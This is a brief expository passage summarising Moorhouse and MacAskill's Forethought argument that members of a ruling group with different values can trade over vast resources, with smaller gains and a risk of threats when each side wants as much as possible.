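A ruling group could put vast resources to good use even if only some of its members cared about doing so. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argue that people with different values can often trade so that each gets most of what they want. A member who wanted palaces on Earth could leave distant galaxies to one who wanted to fill them with happy lives. But they expect much smaller gains when both sides want as many resources as possible, and they worry that some people would make threats instead of offers. Two members who each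 wanted the largest monument would have even less to trade, since only one of them could have it.
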